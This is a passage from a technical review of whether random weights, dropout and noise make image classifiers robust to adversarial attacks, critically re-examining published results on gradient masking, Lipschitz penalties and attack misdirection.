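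(The original theorem has a further weakness, because it concerns the gradient of the loss. Squared loss and cross-entropy can't be negative, so an input with exactly zero loss is at a minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. The gradient therefore vanishes for every single network that reaches zero loss, and no averaging is needed. But a zero gradient at one point does not make a network robust. Bortolussi and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the gradient of the output.)

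### When random noise beats the attack

Carbone and colleagues approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and with variational inference. HMC draws samples whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer. Variational inference needs less computation but fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. They attacked 500 test images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They averaged each gradient over 250 draws of the weights. For comparison, they shifted every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

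| Data set | Posterior | Random shift | One gradient step | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random shifts within the same perturbation limit did more damage than the gradient attacks, whose failure Carbone and colleagues take as support for their theorem. For the MNIST network trained with HMC, PGD left 97 per cent of the images correctly classified, but at most 85 per cent can be safe from every permitted perturbation, so the PGD result reflects gradient masking.

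They also trained more than 1,000 networks of different sizes and found that, with HMC, more accurate networks were more robust to the one-step attack. With variational inference on MNIST, accuracy and robustness seemed negatively related. Both comparisons depend on the same kind of gradient, so masking could also explain the positive trend with HMC.

### Attacking Bayesian networks properly

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind these results and found three faults in the attack. The most basic is that the attack applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, a second time, to the averaged probabilities that a Bayesian network already outputs. With ten classes, this reduces a prediction of 100 per cent to 23 per cent and restricts the loss to between 1.46 and 2.46.

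The network's scores were also so large that the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, which made the gradient exactly zero for many images. Feng and colleagues fixed this by dividing the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the attacked images on the original network.

The remaining fault was that the attack averaged the gradients of the separate losses, although the classifier uses the averaged probability. Suppose the true class has a probability p of 0.6 under one draw of the weights and 0.01 under another. With two classes, the gradient of each separate loss is proportional to 1 − p times the gradient of that draw's score, so the draw that is already fooled gets 71 per cent of the weight. If the attack instead uses the loss of the averaged probability, the factor becomes p(1 − p) and the fooled draw gets only 4 per cent. The attack can then concentrate on the draw that still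 classifies the input correctly.

With these repairs and 40 PGD steps, accuracy on MNIST was 2.2 per cent for the network trained with HMC and 0.1 per cent for the variational one. Feng and colleagues print these figures next to the original 97.0 and 93.8 per cent, but the comparison isn't fair because the new attack had a budget of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST, while the original had 0.1. The networks therefore have no robustness at the standard budget, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the accuracy at 0.1 was due to the faulty attack.

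Feng and colleagues provide a better comparison because they trained both Bayesian and ordinary networks themselves. They used HMC, variational inference, dropout kept on at prediction time, and a variational method that works with the network's functions instead of its weights. The attack drew 10 sets of weights per step, and the network used 100 to classify. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 40-step PGD, with a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10.

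| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| HMC | 0.6 | 6.7 | – |
| Dropout | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Variational, weights | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Variational, functions | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The Bayesian networks are no more robust than the ordinary ones, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller budgets either. Under a weaker attack, a single gradient step on CIFAR-10, the function-based variational network appeared more robust, keeping 43.9 per cent accuracy compared with 24.0 for the ordinary network.

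The results of Feng and colleagues contradict Carbone and colleagues' expectation that the averaging would still give considerable protection to accurate networks of practical size. They do not refute the cancellation theorem, which Feng and colleagues say they don't contest. Feng and colleagues' network for HMC had only about 100,000 parameters, because HMC requires too much computation for larger ones.

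Bortolussi and colleagues report that their Bayesian networks also resisted attacks that use no gradients. This would normally be evidence against gradient masking, but such attacks can be weak, and the repaired gradient attack succeeded on networks of the same kind.

A Bayesian network might still be useful if it were unsure about attacked images and could refuse to classify them. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The network refused the inputs it was least certain about, and its score was its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all refusal rates. Perfect detection of successful attacks would score 87.5 per cent, and refusing at random would score 50. Their attack first made the network misclassify the image and then reduced its uncertainty. On MNIST, the three approximate methods scored between 17.5 and 27.3 per cent, so they mostly refused the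 clean images. HMC scored 60.2 per cent, slightly better than chance, though it scored only 41.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but a more accurate posterior seems to help with detection.

Later work treats Bayesian networks as targets like any others. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, design attacks that push any average over the posterior, such as the mean prediction, towards a value chosen by the attacker. If μ(x) is that average and t is the target, the attacker minimises (μ(x) − t)², whose gradient is

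2 · (μ(x) − t) · ∇μ(x)

Both factors are averages over random weights. Estimating them from the same draws would bias their product, so Arce and colleagues use separate draws for each. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) returns to training Bayesian networks on attacked data, as Adv-BNN did, and includes the two-stage attack of Feng and colleagues in its tests.

### Adding a Lipschitz penalty to random weights

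If random weights don't limit sensitivity, the prior may. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Blaas and Roberts, who varied the prior of a three-layer variational network. Narrow priors gave the network a small Lipschitz constant and better robustness, but it could not fit the data. With wide priors, the network fit the data but had a larger Lipschitz constant and was less robust. This is consistent with the weight decay that a narrow Gaussian prior adds.

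In 2021, Zhang, Hua and colleagues, in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, constrained the random matrices more directly. Let a layer compute f(x) = φ(Wx + b), where φ is the activation. For any perturbation ξ, they prove that

E‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lip(φ) · E‖W‖ · ‖ξ‖

This is the usual bound for a single layer, averaged over draws of the weights. It assumes both inputs are evaluated with the same draw. The averaged output can't change by more than the average size of the change across draws, so the bound also applies to the averaged prediction.

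Computing E‖W‖ directly is slow, because it takes many draws and an iterative calculation of the spectral norm for each. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise an upper limit. Let M be the matrix of mean weights, A the matrix of their standard deviations, and G Gaussian noise with those standard deviations. Then, for some constant c,

E‖W‖ ≤ ‖M‖ + c · (longest row of A + longest column of A + E[largest |Gᵢⱼ|])

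For a 512 × 512 matrix with all standard deviations equal to 0.05, the longest row and the longest column each have length 1.13, and the largest noise entry is about 0.24. With c = 1, the limit is therefore ‖M‖ + 2.5. Zhang and colleagues drop c, square the limit for each layer and add the sum of the squares to the training loss. Training with this penalty took 410 seconds per epoch, compared with 1,655 seconds for penalising E‖W‖ directly.

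(Their algorithm multiplies all the standard deviations by one shared random number instead of drawing separate noise for each weight. This makes the last term too small, about 0.04 in the example, but it matters little next to the row and column lengths.)

They compared variational networks with and without the penalty. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over three runs, for several ℓ∞ budgets.

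| Network and data set | Budget | One step, no penalty | One step, penalty | PGD, no penalty | PGD, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 83.7 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.16 | 9.0 | 43.7 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.08 | 56.0 | 60.3 | 36.5 | 49.2 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 24.3 | 31.7 | 19.2 | 29.7 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.04 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 32.8 | 39.9 |

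The penalty lowered clean accuracy by about 0.2 points on MNIST, and by 5.6 and 2.6 points for the two networks on Fashion-MNIST. The most striking gain was for the fully connected MNIST network at a budget of 0.16, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points under the one-step attack but by only 5.3 under PGD. Most of the images that withstood the one-step attack therefore still had adversarial examples within the budget, and the gradient at the starting point had merely become a worse guide to them. The gain of 12.7 points for the convolutional MNIST network is also uncertain, since individual runs with the penalty differed from their mean by up to 10.8 points.

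When the fully connected MNIST network was also trained on attacked images, the penalty barely raised accuracy under PGD at 0.16, from 40.1 to 40.7 per cent, but at 0.22 it raised accuracy from 11.2 to 16.5 per cent.

Feng and colleagues also found faults in this attack. It computed its gradients from a single random draw of the weights, and its PGD step size was 10,000, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each step therefore pushed every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its permitted range, so the attack could hardly refine a perturbation. After they fixed these faults, the accuracy of the penalised network at 0.16 fell from 44.2 to 24.0 per cent under the one-step attack and from 11.4 to 4.2 per cent under PGD. At 0.3, accuracy under PGD was only 0.04 per cent.

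Feng and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings no significant gain. Their published figures don't establish that, because they cover only the network with the penalty. The network without it might have done even worse under the repaired attack.

### What the added constraint implies

The best evidence that a spectral norm penalty can reduce these networks' sensitivity further than random weights alone comes from the weights, because the attacks were faulty. Zhang and colleagues estimated E‖W‖ for each layer during training on MNIST and found that the penalty reduced it with little loss of clean accuracy, so random weights alone had left the spectral norms higher than they needed to be.

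The randomness could still have lowered the norms somewhat, with the penalty lowering them further. Testing this would require ordinary networks trained on the same data, with and without the same penalty, but Zhang and colleagues compared only Bayesian networks. The spectral norms also give only the layer-by-layer bound, which may be far above the true Lipschitz constant.

The penalty also makes the network less random, because it grows with the standard deviations of the weights and so pushes them down. Zhang and colleagues prove for a single linear layer that one training step with the penalty leaves less uncertainty from the weights than a step without it. They regard this as a further sign of robustness, but that doesn't follow, since a network can be confidently wrong. Less random weights should, however, make a gradient from a single draw more useful to an attacker. If accuracy under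 such an attack still rises, the reason is unlikely to be that the gradients mislead the attacker more.

### Choosing which layers to skip

*Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* tries to make the randomness itself supply the constraint. When stochastic depth skips a layer, that layer passes its input on unchanged and has Lipschitz constant 1. If a layer has constant ℓ and the network skips it with probability p, its expected factor in the layer-by-layer bound is

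(1 − p) · ℓ + p

For ℓ = 2 and p = 0.1, this is 1.9. The paper simplifies the expression to 1 − p + pℓ, which swaps the two probabilities and gives 1.1. With this mistake, skipping a layer more often raises the bound instead of lowering it. The condition derived from it can't be met for the chosen target constant of 0.7, because the skipping probabilities would have to add up to a negative number.

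The schedule used in the experiments doesn't come from that condition. For layer l of 12, it sets

p(l) = 1 − 0.7^(l/12)

so the probability rises from 3 per cent at the first layer to 30 per cent at the last. (The paper lists 2.5 and 9.9 per cent, which don't match its formula.) If every layer had constant 2, the product for the full network would be 4,096. This schedule would lower the expected product to about 1,380, nowhere near 0.7. And if the network stops skipping layers at prediction time, the reduction disappears, unless training has also changed the weights.

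The experiments used a small pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and included AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The second baseline was a linear schedule with a maximum skipping probability of 10 per cent. The last row gives the average local Lipschitz constant, estimated with perturbations of Euclidean length 1/255. The other rows give accuracies in per cent.

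| Measure | No skipping | Linear schedule | Lipschitz-guided schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.0 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| One gradient step | 46.5 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 30.4 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| AutoAttack, first component | 29.2 | 24.9 | 32.1 |
| AutoAttack, other components | 28.5 | 24.1 | 31.1 |
| Average local constant | 0.0111 | 0.0153 | 0.0119 |

The guided schedule gains 2.7 points under PGD and about the same under AutoAttack, so a badly tuned PGD attack probably doesn't fully explain the gain. But the results have no error estimates, and a difference of this size could come from chance variation between training runs. The baseline is also surprisingly robust, keeping 30.4 per cent accuracy without any training on attacked images, whereas the ordinary 18-layer network of Feng and colleagues kept 4.7 per cent at the same budget. The architectures differ, but a gap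 this large suggests that the attacks may have been too weak. If the network also skips layers at random during prediction, the attacker should average over those choices, and the paper doesn't report any such averaging.

Random skipping alone, with the linear schedule, made the network less robust than no skipping. The guided schedule did better, but the network's average, median and maximum local Lipschitz constants were all slightly higher than without skipping, so lower sensitivity doesn't explain the improvement.

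## Attacks computed on one random draw and tested on another

A network can resist an attack without being less sensitive to its input if the attack pushes the input in the wrong direction. Däubener and Fischer base their account of stochastic networks on this possibility. The attacker and the defender use different random draws, so the boundaries between classes are in slightly different places in their networks. The shortest way across the attacker's boundary is usually not the shortest way across the defender's.

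*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) describes an early version of the idea, in which the defender trains a pool of networks and answers each query with one chosen at random. The paper links the success of transferred attacks to how widely the trained networks differ. Its attacker knows only one network in the pool, whereas Däubener and Fischer consider a stronger attacker who can draw from the same distribution as the defender as often as time allows.

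### The distance along the attack

Their main theorem covers classifiers whose scores are linear in the input. Let δ be the perturbation that the attacker has computed. On the defender's draws, let M be the lead of the true class over some rival class, and let g be the gradient of that lead with respect to the input. The lead falls fastest in the direction −g. If α is the angle between δ and −g, then moving the input by δ reduces the lead by |g| · |δ| · cos α. The distance to the boundary along the attack is therefore

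r = M / (|g| · cos α)

when cos α is positive, and infinite otherwise. The attack fails exactly when r is greater than |δ| for every rival class.

Suppose the lead is 0.5 and the gradient has length 1. An attacker who moves in exactly the right direction crosses the boundary after a distance of 0.5. If the attack is 60 degrees off, cos α is 0.5 and the distance doubles to 1. At 90 degrees or more, the attacker never crosses the boundary.

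The margin and the gradient length also determine the robustness of an ordinary network. Training noise could improve either of them, so the regularisation account covers both. (Averaging can also shorten the gradient if the gradients of different draws partly cancel.) Only the angle is specific to randomness. Against an ordinary linear classifier with two classes, an attacker who follows the gradient of the margin always has cos α = 1.

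Real networks are not linear, so Däubener and Fischer also prove a sufficient condition for the attack to fail when the scores' gradients change by at most β per unit of distance. This condition adds (β/2) · |δ| to the denominator. (The added term should be β · |δ|, because the lead is a difference of two scores and its gradient can change twice as fast as either score's.) They tested both conditions on 100 Fashion-MNIST images, using a Bayesian network smoothed with input noise. The share of images that met the linear condition closely matched the network's accuracy under short attacks. The condition with β was much too strict because the available bound on β was 20, and almost no images met it once the attacks became longer.

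### How many draws the attacker needs

In the simplest attack, the attacker averages the gradient of the margin over k draws and takes one step along the result. Let μ be the mean gradient over all possible draws, and let each of its d coordinates vary from draw to draw with standard deviation s. The attacker's average is then μ plus an error of length about s · √(d/k). In high dimensions this error is almost at right angles to μ, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the cosine of the angle between the attack and the mean gradient:

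cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + d·s² / (k·|μ|²))

With |μ| = 1, s = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the fraction under the root is 10/k. The last column of the table shows how far the attacker must move, on average, compared with an attacker who knows μ exactly.

| Draws averaged | Cosine with the mean gradient | Angle | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 72° | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 18° | 1.05 |
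| 1,000 | 0.995 | 6° | 1.005 |

The noise in each coordinate is only a tenth of the mean gradient's length, but over a thousand coordinates it adds up to a vector more than three times as long as the mean gradient. The gradient from a single draw therefore points mostly in a useless direction.

Däubener and Fischer conjecture, without deriving a formula of this kind, that the expected angle grows in proportion to the variance of the gradient and in inverse proportion to the length of its mean. To support this, they drew pairs of Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions and found that larger variances and shorter means gave larger angles. The relation can't be strictly proportional, though, because the expected angle levels off at 90 degrees. The angle depends on the ratio of the total variance d·s² to |μ|². To reach a cosine of 0.95, the attacker needs a number of draws about ten times this ratio.

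A defence with a low ratio gains very little from misdirection. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to be effective.

Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, find the direction with less computation by replacing the random weights with their means and attacking the resulting ordinary network. For a linear model, this gives μ exactly from a single gradient. For small convolutional networks, a one-step attack on the mean weights was about as strong as one averaged over five draws on MNIST, or seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch of images, compared with 366 for the five draws. However, running PGD on the mean-weight network made the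 attack worse overall, because the perturbation became too specific to that network. In a nonlinear network, the output at the mean weights differs from the mean output, and a longer attack can exploit features that only the mean-weight network has.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes the attacker's task as a transfer problem, in which a perturbation built on some members of an infinite ensemble has to work on members the attacker has never seen. The paper tests four techniques that help perturbations transfer between ordinary networks. Only one strengthened the attack in every setting. It halves the gradients that pass through the residual blocks, so that the skip connections count for more. The paper suggests that this technique works because its gradients agree better across draws and so have lower variance.

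### What remains after unlimited sampling

Däubener and Fischer argue that with more sampling, the defender's advantage "can be decreased but not fully counterbalanced". Even if the attacker knows μ perfectly, the defender's draws are still random, so the angle between their gradient and μ stays above zero.

An identity in the same paper points to a different conclusion. The denominator of r, |g| · cos α, is the inner product of the defender's gradient (with its sign reversed) and the attacker's unit direction u. The two come from independent draws, so the mean of the product is the product of the means:

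E[|g| · cos α] = μ · E[u]

Here μ is the mean of −g. As the attacker averages over more draws, u approaches μ/|μ|, and the right-hand side approaches |μ|. A deterministic network whose output is the exact averaged prediction has a gradient of length |μ|, and the denominator is the same for an attacker who knows that gradient.

The angle doesn't protect the network in this limit because the defender's gradient is longer than μ by just enough to compensate. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a network that classifies with a single draw has a gradient of length √11, or about 3.3, at a cosine of 0.30 to the attack, so the product is 1. If the network averages over 100 draws, the length is 1.05 and the cosine is 0.95, and the product is again 1.

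The statement is true if we compare the attacker with someone who knows the defender's draw in advance. That person could follow the gradient of the single-draw network, which has length 3.3, and would need less than a third of the distance. Randomness does prevent the attacker from doing this. But testing whether noise makes a network more robust requires a comparison with a network without noise, and knowing the draw shortens the distance only because individual draws are so steep.

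Whether an attack succeeds still depends partly on the draw. In the example, the slope of a single draw along the ideal attack direction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the margin is fixed, an attack just long enough for the average network succeeds on half of the draws, and one 30 per cent longer succeeds on about 99 per cent. The same variation lets some slightly shorter attacks succeed, so it doesn't clearly favour the defender. With 100 draws at prediction time, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the effect is negligible.

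He, Rakin and Fan, who developed parametric noise injection, found that the accuracy of their noisy network stopped falling as the attack took more steps and settled above that of the network without noise. Däubener and Fischer suggest that the remaining angle might explain this. But if those steps averaged out the noise, the identity implies that the explanation must be the margin or the mean gradient instead, at least where the network is close to linear.

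The identity also implies that the number of draws the defender uses should hardly matter, and this matches the experiments. Increasing the number of prediction draws from 1 to 100 changed adversarial accuracy by less than one point for five of Däubener and Fischer's six networks. For the sixth, adversarial accuracy rose from 44.7 to 48.0 per cent, and accuracy on clean images rose by 6.6 points.

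### Evidence from more and less variable networks

Those six networks form three pairs. On Fashion-MNIST, one pair has random weights in two hidden layers of 128 units. Both networks use the same kind of weight distribution, but one is a Bayesian network fitted by variational inference and the other, which Däubener and Fischer call an infinite mixture, is fitted by maximum likelihood. Another pair adds Gaussian noise to the image, with a variance of 0.05 or 0.1. On CIFAR-10, two 28-layer networks use dropout with a probability of 0.3 or 0.6 during training and prediction.

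The main attack takes a single step along the gradient, with a Euclidean length of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. In the table, the attacker and the defender each average over 100 draws. The gradient is of the correct class's output, and its deviation is the standard deviation of an average coordinate. Accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Gradient length | Gradient deviation | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
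|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.522 | 0.032 | 85.2 | 36.5 |
| Infinite mixture | 0.504 | 0.096 | 85.7 | 48.0 |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 49.0 | 1.57 | 88.6 | 35.9 |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 48.8 | 1.83 | 88.3 | 39.7 |
| Dropout, 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.000 | 92.7 | 42.8 |
| Dropout, 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 93.7 | 47.0 |

In every pair, the network whose predictions vary more is also more robust. Däubener and Fischer attribute this to larger angles, but the three pairs don't support that explanation equally well.

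The infinite mixture fits it best. Its gradient is only 3 per cent shorter than the Bayesian network's, while the deviation is three times as large. Fashion-MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the ratio of total variance to squared mean length is about 3 for the Bayesian network and 28 for the mixture. By the formula for the cosine, an attacker who averages over 100 draws reaches about 0.99 against the Bayesian network and 0.88 against the mixture. If the margins are equal, the mixture's larger angle adds about 12 per cent to the distance that the attack has to cover, and its shorter gradient adds about 3 per cent. On the crude assumption that the Bayesian network's accuracy falls evenly as the attack gets longer, these two effects account for six or seven of the 11.5 points between the networks. (The estimate uses averages over 1,000 images, which may hide large differences between them.)

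Most of that benefit would disappear if the attacker used more draws. With 1,000 draws, the cosine against the mixture should also reach 0.99. Part of the gap also comes from probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which again made the cross-entropy gradient uninformative. When Däubener and Fischer attacked the scores instead of the probabilities, the attack on the mixture became stronger, but the attack on the Bayesian network did not.

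The dropout pair looks more like regularisation. The gradient is 16 per cent shorter with more dropout, and its deviation rounds to zero for both networks. If the reported deviation is accurate, it is below 0.00005 in each of 3,072 coordinates, so even a single draw would have a cosine of about 0.999 with the mean gradient, and there would be almost no misdirection. Gradients that differ so little can't cancel when averaged, so the shortening would have to come from a change in the weights.

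But the deviation may not be a reliable summary. Both dropout networks lost accuracy when the attacker used more draws, which should not happen if every draw gives the same gradient. Perhaps most images have confident predictions and almost no gradient, while the gradient varies a lot for the few images close to a boundary. The shorter mean gradient may also be unreliable as evidence, because the gradient of a probability also shrinks when a network becomes more confident, even if the boundary does not move.

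For the pair with input noise, neither the gradient lengths nor the cosines differ enough to explain a difference of 3.8 points. The gradient lengths differ by no more than half a per cent, and with 100 draws both cosines should exceed 0.99. That leaves the margin, or some curvature that the linear theorem ignores, as the explanation. Däubener and Fischer mention that training with more input noise is known to go with a smaller Lipschitz constant.

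A one-step attack is too weak to decide between these readings, since the gradient may change quickly near the original image. The CIFAR-10 attack also moved each image only about a sixth of the Euclidean distance that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. Däubener and Fischer repeated the tests on the random-weight and dropout pairs with 100 steps of PGD, drawing fresh noise at each step. Accuracy fell for all four networks, but the more variable network in each pair remained more accurate. The ranking is therefore less likely to be an accident of the one-step attack, although uninformative cross-entropy gradients would hinder PGD as well.

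There is a cleaner way to measure misdirection, which is to keep the network fixed and change only the number of attack draws. The margin and the mean gradient then stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from a better attack direction. Däubener and Fischer did this with a network that others had trained adversarially on CIFAR-100, and to whose last layer they added random weights afterwards. Under an ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 48.0 per cent when the attacker used one draw, 45.0 with five and 43.9 with ten. The average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and then 0.27. Misdirection was therefore worth at least 4.1 points against the one-draw attack. Most of that was gone after five draws, and most of the remaining accuracy seems to have some other source. (The cosine levelled off far below 1 partly because ℓ∞ attacks follow the signs of the gradient's entries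 and not the gradient itself.)

### Training the draws to disagree

*GradDiv* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2021) shows that attacks based on averaged gradients are less effective when the individual gradients point in more varied directions. It therefore adds a training term that discourages the gradients from concentrating around one direction.

Part of the benefit can remain even if the attacker samples without limit. Suppose half of the draws have the gradient (1, 3) and the other half (1, −3). Each gradient has length 3.2, but their mean is (1, 0), with length 1. An attacker who uses a single draw moves mostly along the second coordinate, where the effects cancel on average. An attacker who uses many draws finds the right direction, but must still move 3.2 times as far as against either network alone. This remaining benefit comes from averaging the networks rather than misdirecting the attacker.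 It requires the gradients to keep cancelling along the whole path of the attack, which a penalty at the training images can't guarantee.

Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, train Bayesian networks with penalties on the unit gradient u, the input gradient divided by its own length. Their mean penalty is the squared length of the average of u over ten draws. Since u always has length 1, its total variance equals 1 minus this penalty, so making the penalty small spreads the directions out. Another term rewards a large sum of the absolute entries of u, so that each network depends on many pixels instead of a few. (They also tried a term that equalises the variance across pixels, which added little on CIFAR-10.)

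None of these terms limits the length of the gradient, because dividing by the length removes it. A network could become ten times steeper without changing the penalties, so they don't directly constrain the Lipschitz constant.

The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD with ten draws per gradient and under transferred attacks, which are adversarial images that others had computed on a different network. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. "Stored attacks" means the training set also included adversarial images computed once, in advance, on an ordinary network.

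| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, transferred | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 57.8 | 5.9 | 58.0 |
| Bayesian | 0.9 | 56.4 | 5.6 | 24.5 |
| Mean penalty | 55.2 | 60.1 | 6.1 | 64.1 |
| Mean and many-pixel penalties | 94.0 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| Bayesian, stored attacks | 2.1 | 93.6 | 57.0 | 84.3 |
| Both penalties, stored attacks | 95.8 | 89.9 | 72.3 | 84.8 |

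On MNIST, the network with both penalties kept 94.0 per cent accuracy under PGD but only 54.3 per cent against the transferred images. Adversarial examples therefore existed for at least 45.7 per cent of the test images, and PGD missed most of them. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties may be obscuring the gradients on MNIST. They are more confident about CIFAR-10, because PGD lowered accuracy more than the transferred images did.

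That comparison shows only that PGD was the better of two attacks. When the attack budget on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.015 to 0.07, the accuracy of the network with both penalties and stored attacks went from 73.2 to 73.0 per cent, while Adv-BNN's fell from 68.7 to 18.6 per cent. Because nearly five times the budget barely lowered the first network's accuracy, the attack on it had probably stopped making progress.

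The many-pixel term is also an odd choice against ℓ∞ attacks. For a gradient of a given length, these attacks can change a score most when the gradient is spread evenly over all pixels. On MNIST, the change can then be 28 times as large as when the score depends on a single pixel. The term should therefore make each individual network more vulnerable, unless it also shortens the gradient. Yet it coincided with a rise in PGD accuracy from 55.2 to 94.0 per cent on MNIST and from 6.1 to 47.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. This rise is easier to explain if the attack was going in the wrong direction.

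A network's internal features can become more variable without its gradients doing so. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, add Gaussian noise to the features just before the final layer and reward large noise during training. They report 79.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. If the final layer is linear, the noise shifts the class scores by an amount that doesn't depend on the image. The gradient of the margin is therefore the same on every draw, so an attacker who follows it faces no sampling error. The noise can still disrupt attacks on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient depends on the noisy probabilities.

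With a finite set of networks, the attacker can average over all of them and avoid sampling error. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity* (2020) trains one network with several output heads that are made to differ, and chooses a head at random for each prediction. When the attack used the average loss of all the heads at every step, accuracy was almost the same as under an attack that picked heads at random. Each head was also robust when attacked alone. Training for diversity seems to have made each head more robust here, and misdirection contributed very little.

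## Separating the effect of training noise from that of prediction noise

The fourth premise of the Lipschitz argument is that regularisation, rather than something else, produces the robustness. Four networks of the same design would be enough to test this: one without noise, one with training noise only, one with prediction noise only and one with both. The table shows the results expected under each account, where "gain" means higher adversarial accuracy than the network without noise.

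| Training noise | Prediction noise | If regularisation does the work | If averaging does | If misdirection does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Most of the gain | No gain | No gain |
| No | Yes | No gain | Gain, if the network still classifies well | Gain that shrinks with more attack draws |
| Yes | Yes | Full gain | Full gain | Gain that shrinks with more attack draws |

The test needs attacks that have converged. Against the networks with prediction noise, the attacker should use EOT and keep adding noise draws and attack steps until accuracy stops falling. Testing the Lipschitz explanation also requires measuring the steepest slope of the margin near each test image, divided by the margin at that image. If the network with training noise only is robust but this ratio has not fallen, a smaller local Lipschitz constant isn't the reason for its robustness.

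### The ablation of random self-ensemble

Liu and colleagues ran a version of this comparison for random self-ensemble, with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. With prediction noise alone, the network was only about 20 per cent accurate before any attack, so we can't learn much about robustness from it. Training noise alone gave a usable classifier, but under weaker attacks it was less accurate than the network with both kinds of noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging at prediction time is crucial.

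The experiment doesn't establish that, because switching off the prediction noise has two effects. It removes the averaging and gives the attacker exact gradients instead of noisy estimates. The network with both kinds of noise may do better because its averaged prediction is harder to change, or because the attack on it is weaker.

Keeping the noise at prediction may also give higher accuracy for a reason unrelated to attacks. The network was trained only on noisy images, with noise typically of length about 11, and its batch-normalisation layers stored the averages of noisy activations. Without noise, it may therefore misclassify more clean images, which would lower its accuracy under a weak attack because that accuracy is close to clean accuracy.

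Another experiment kept the prediction noise and changed only the number of draws. Averaging over 50 draws instead of using one raised accuracy by about 8 points under weak attacks, but lowered it once the average perturbation was longer than about 0.93. Liu and colleagues suggest that most draws are wrong under a strong attack, so a single draw is more likely to be right than the group. A majority vote of 50 draws is right more than 99 per cent of the time if each draw is right with probability 0.7, but almost always wrong if that probability is 0.3. Because averaging amplifies whichever answer is already more common, the 8-point gain doesn't show that averaging moved the class boundary further away.

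*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* also casts doubt on the ensemble explanation and reports that the type of noise made no difference to robustness. Noise in the internal layers alone was not enough for high robustness, which required noise in every layer.

### What the Carlini–Wagner figures measure

The best-known result for random self-ensemble is 86.1 per cent accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 8.9 per cent for an undefended network. The attack minimises

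c · g(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where g is roughly the margin and c sets how much the attacker cares about changing the class rather than keeping the perturbation short. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with VGG16.

| Network | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.06 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.4 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| One-step adversarial training | 27.0 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
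| Weak training noise, bounded ReLU | 75.1 | 47.9 | 30.9 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| Random self-ensemble | 90.0 | 86.1 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 34.8 |

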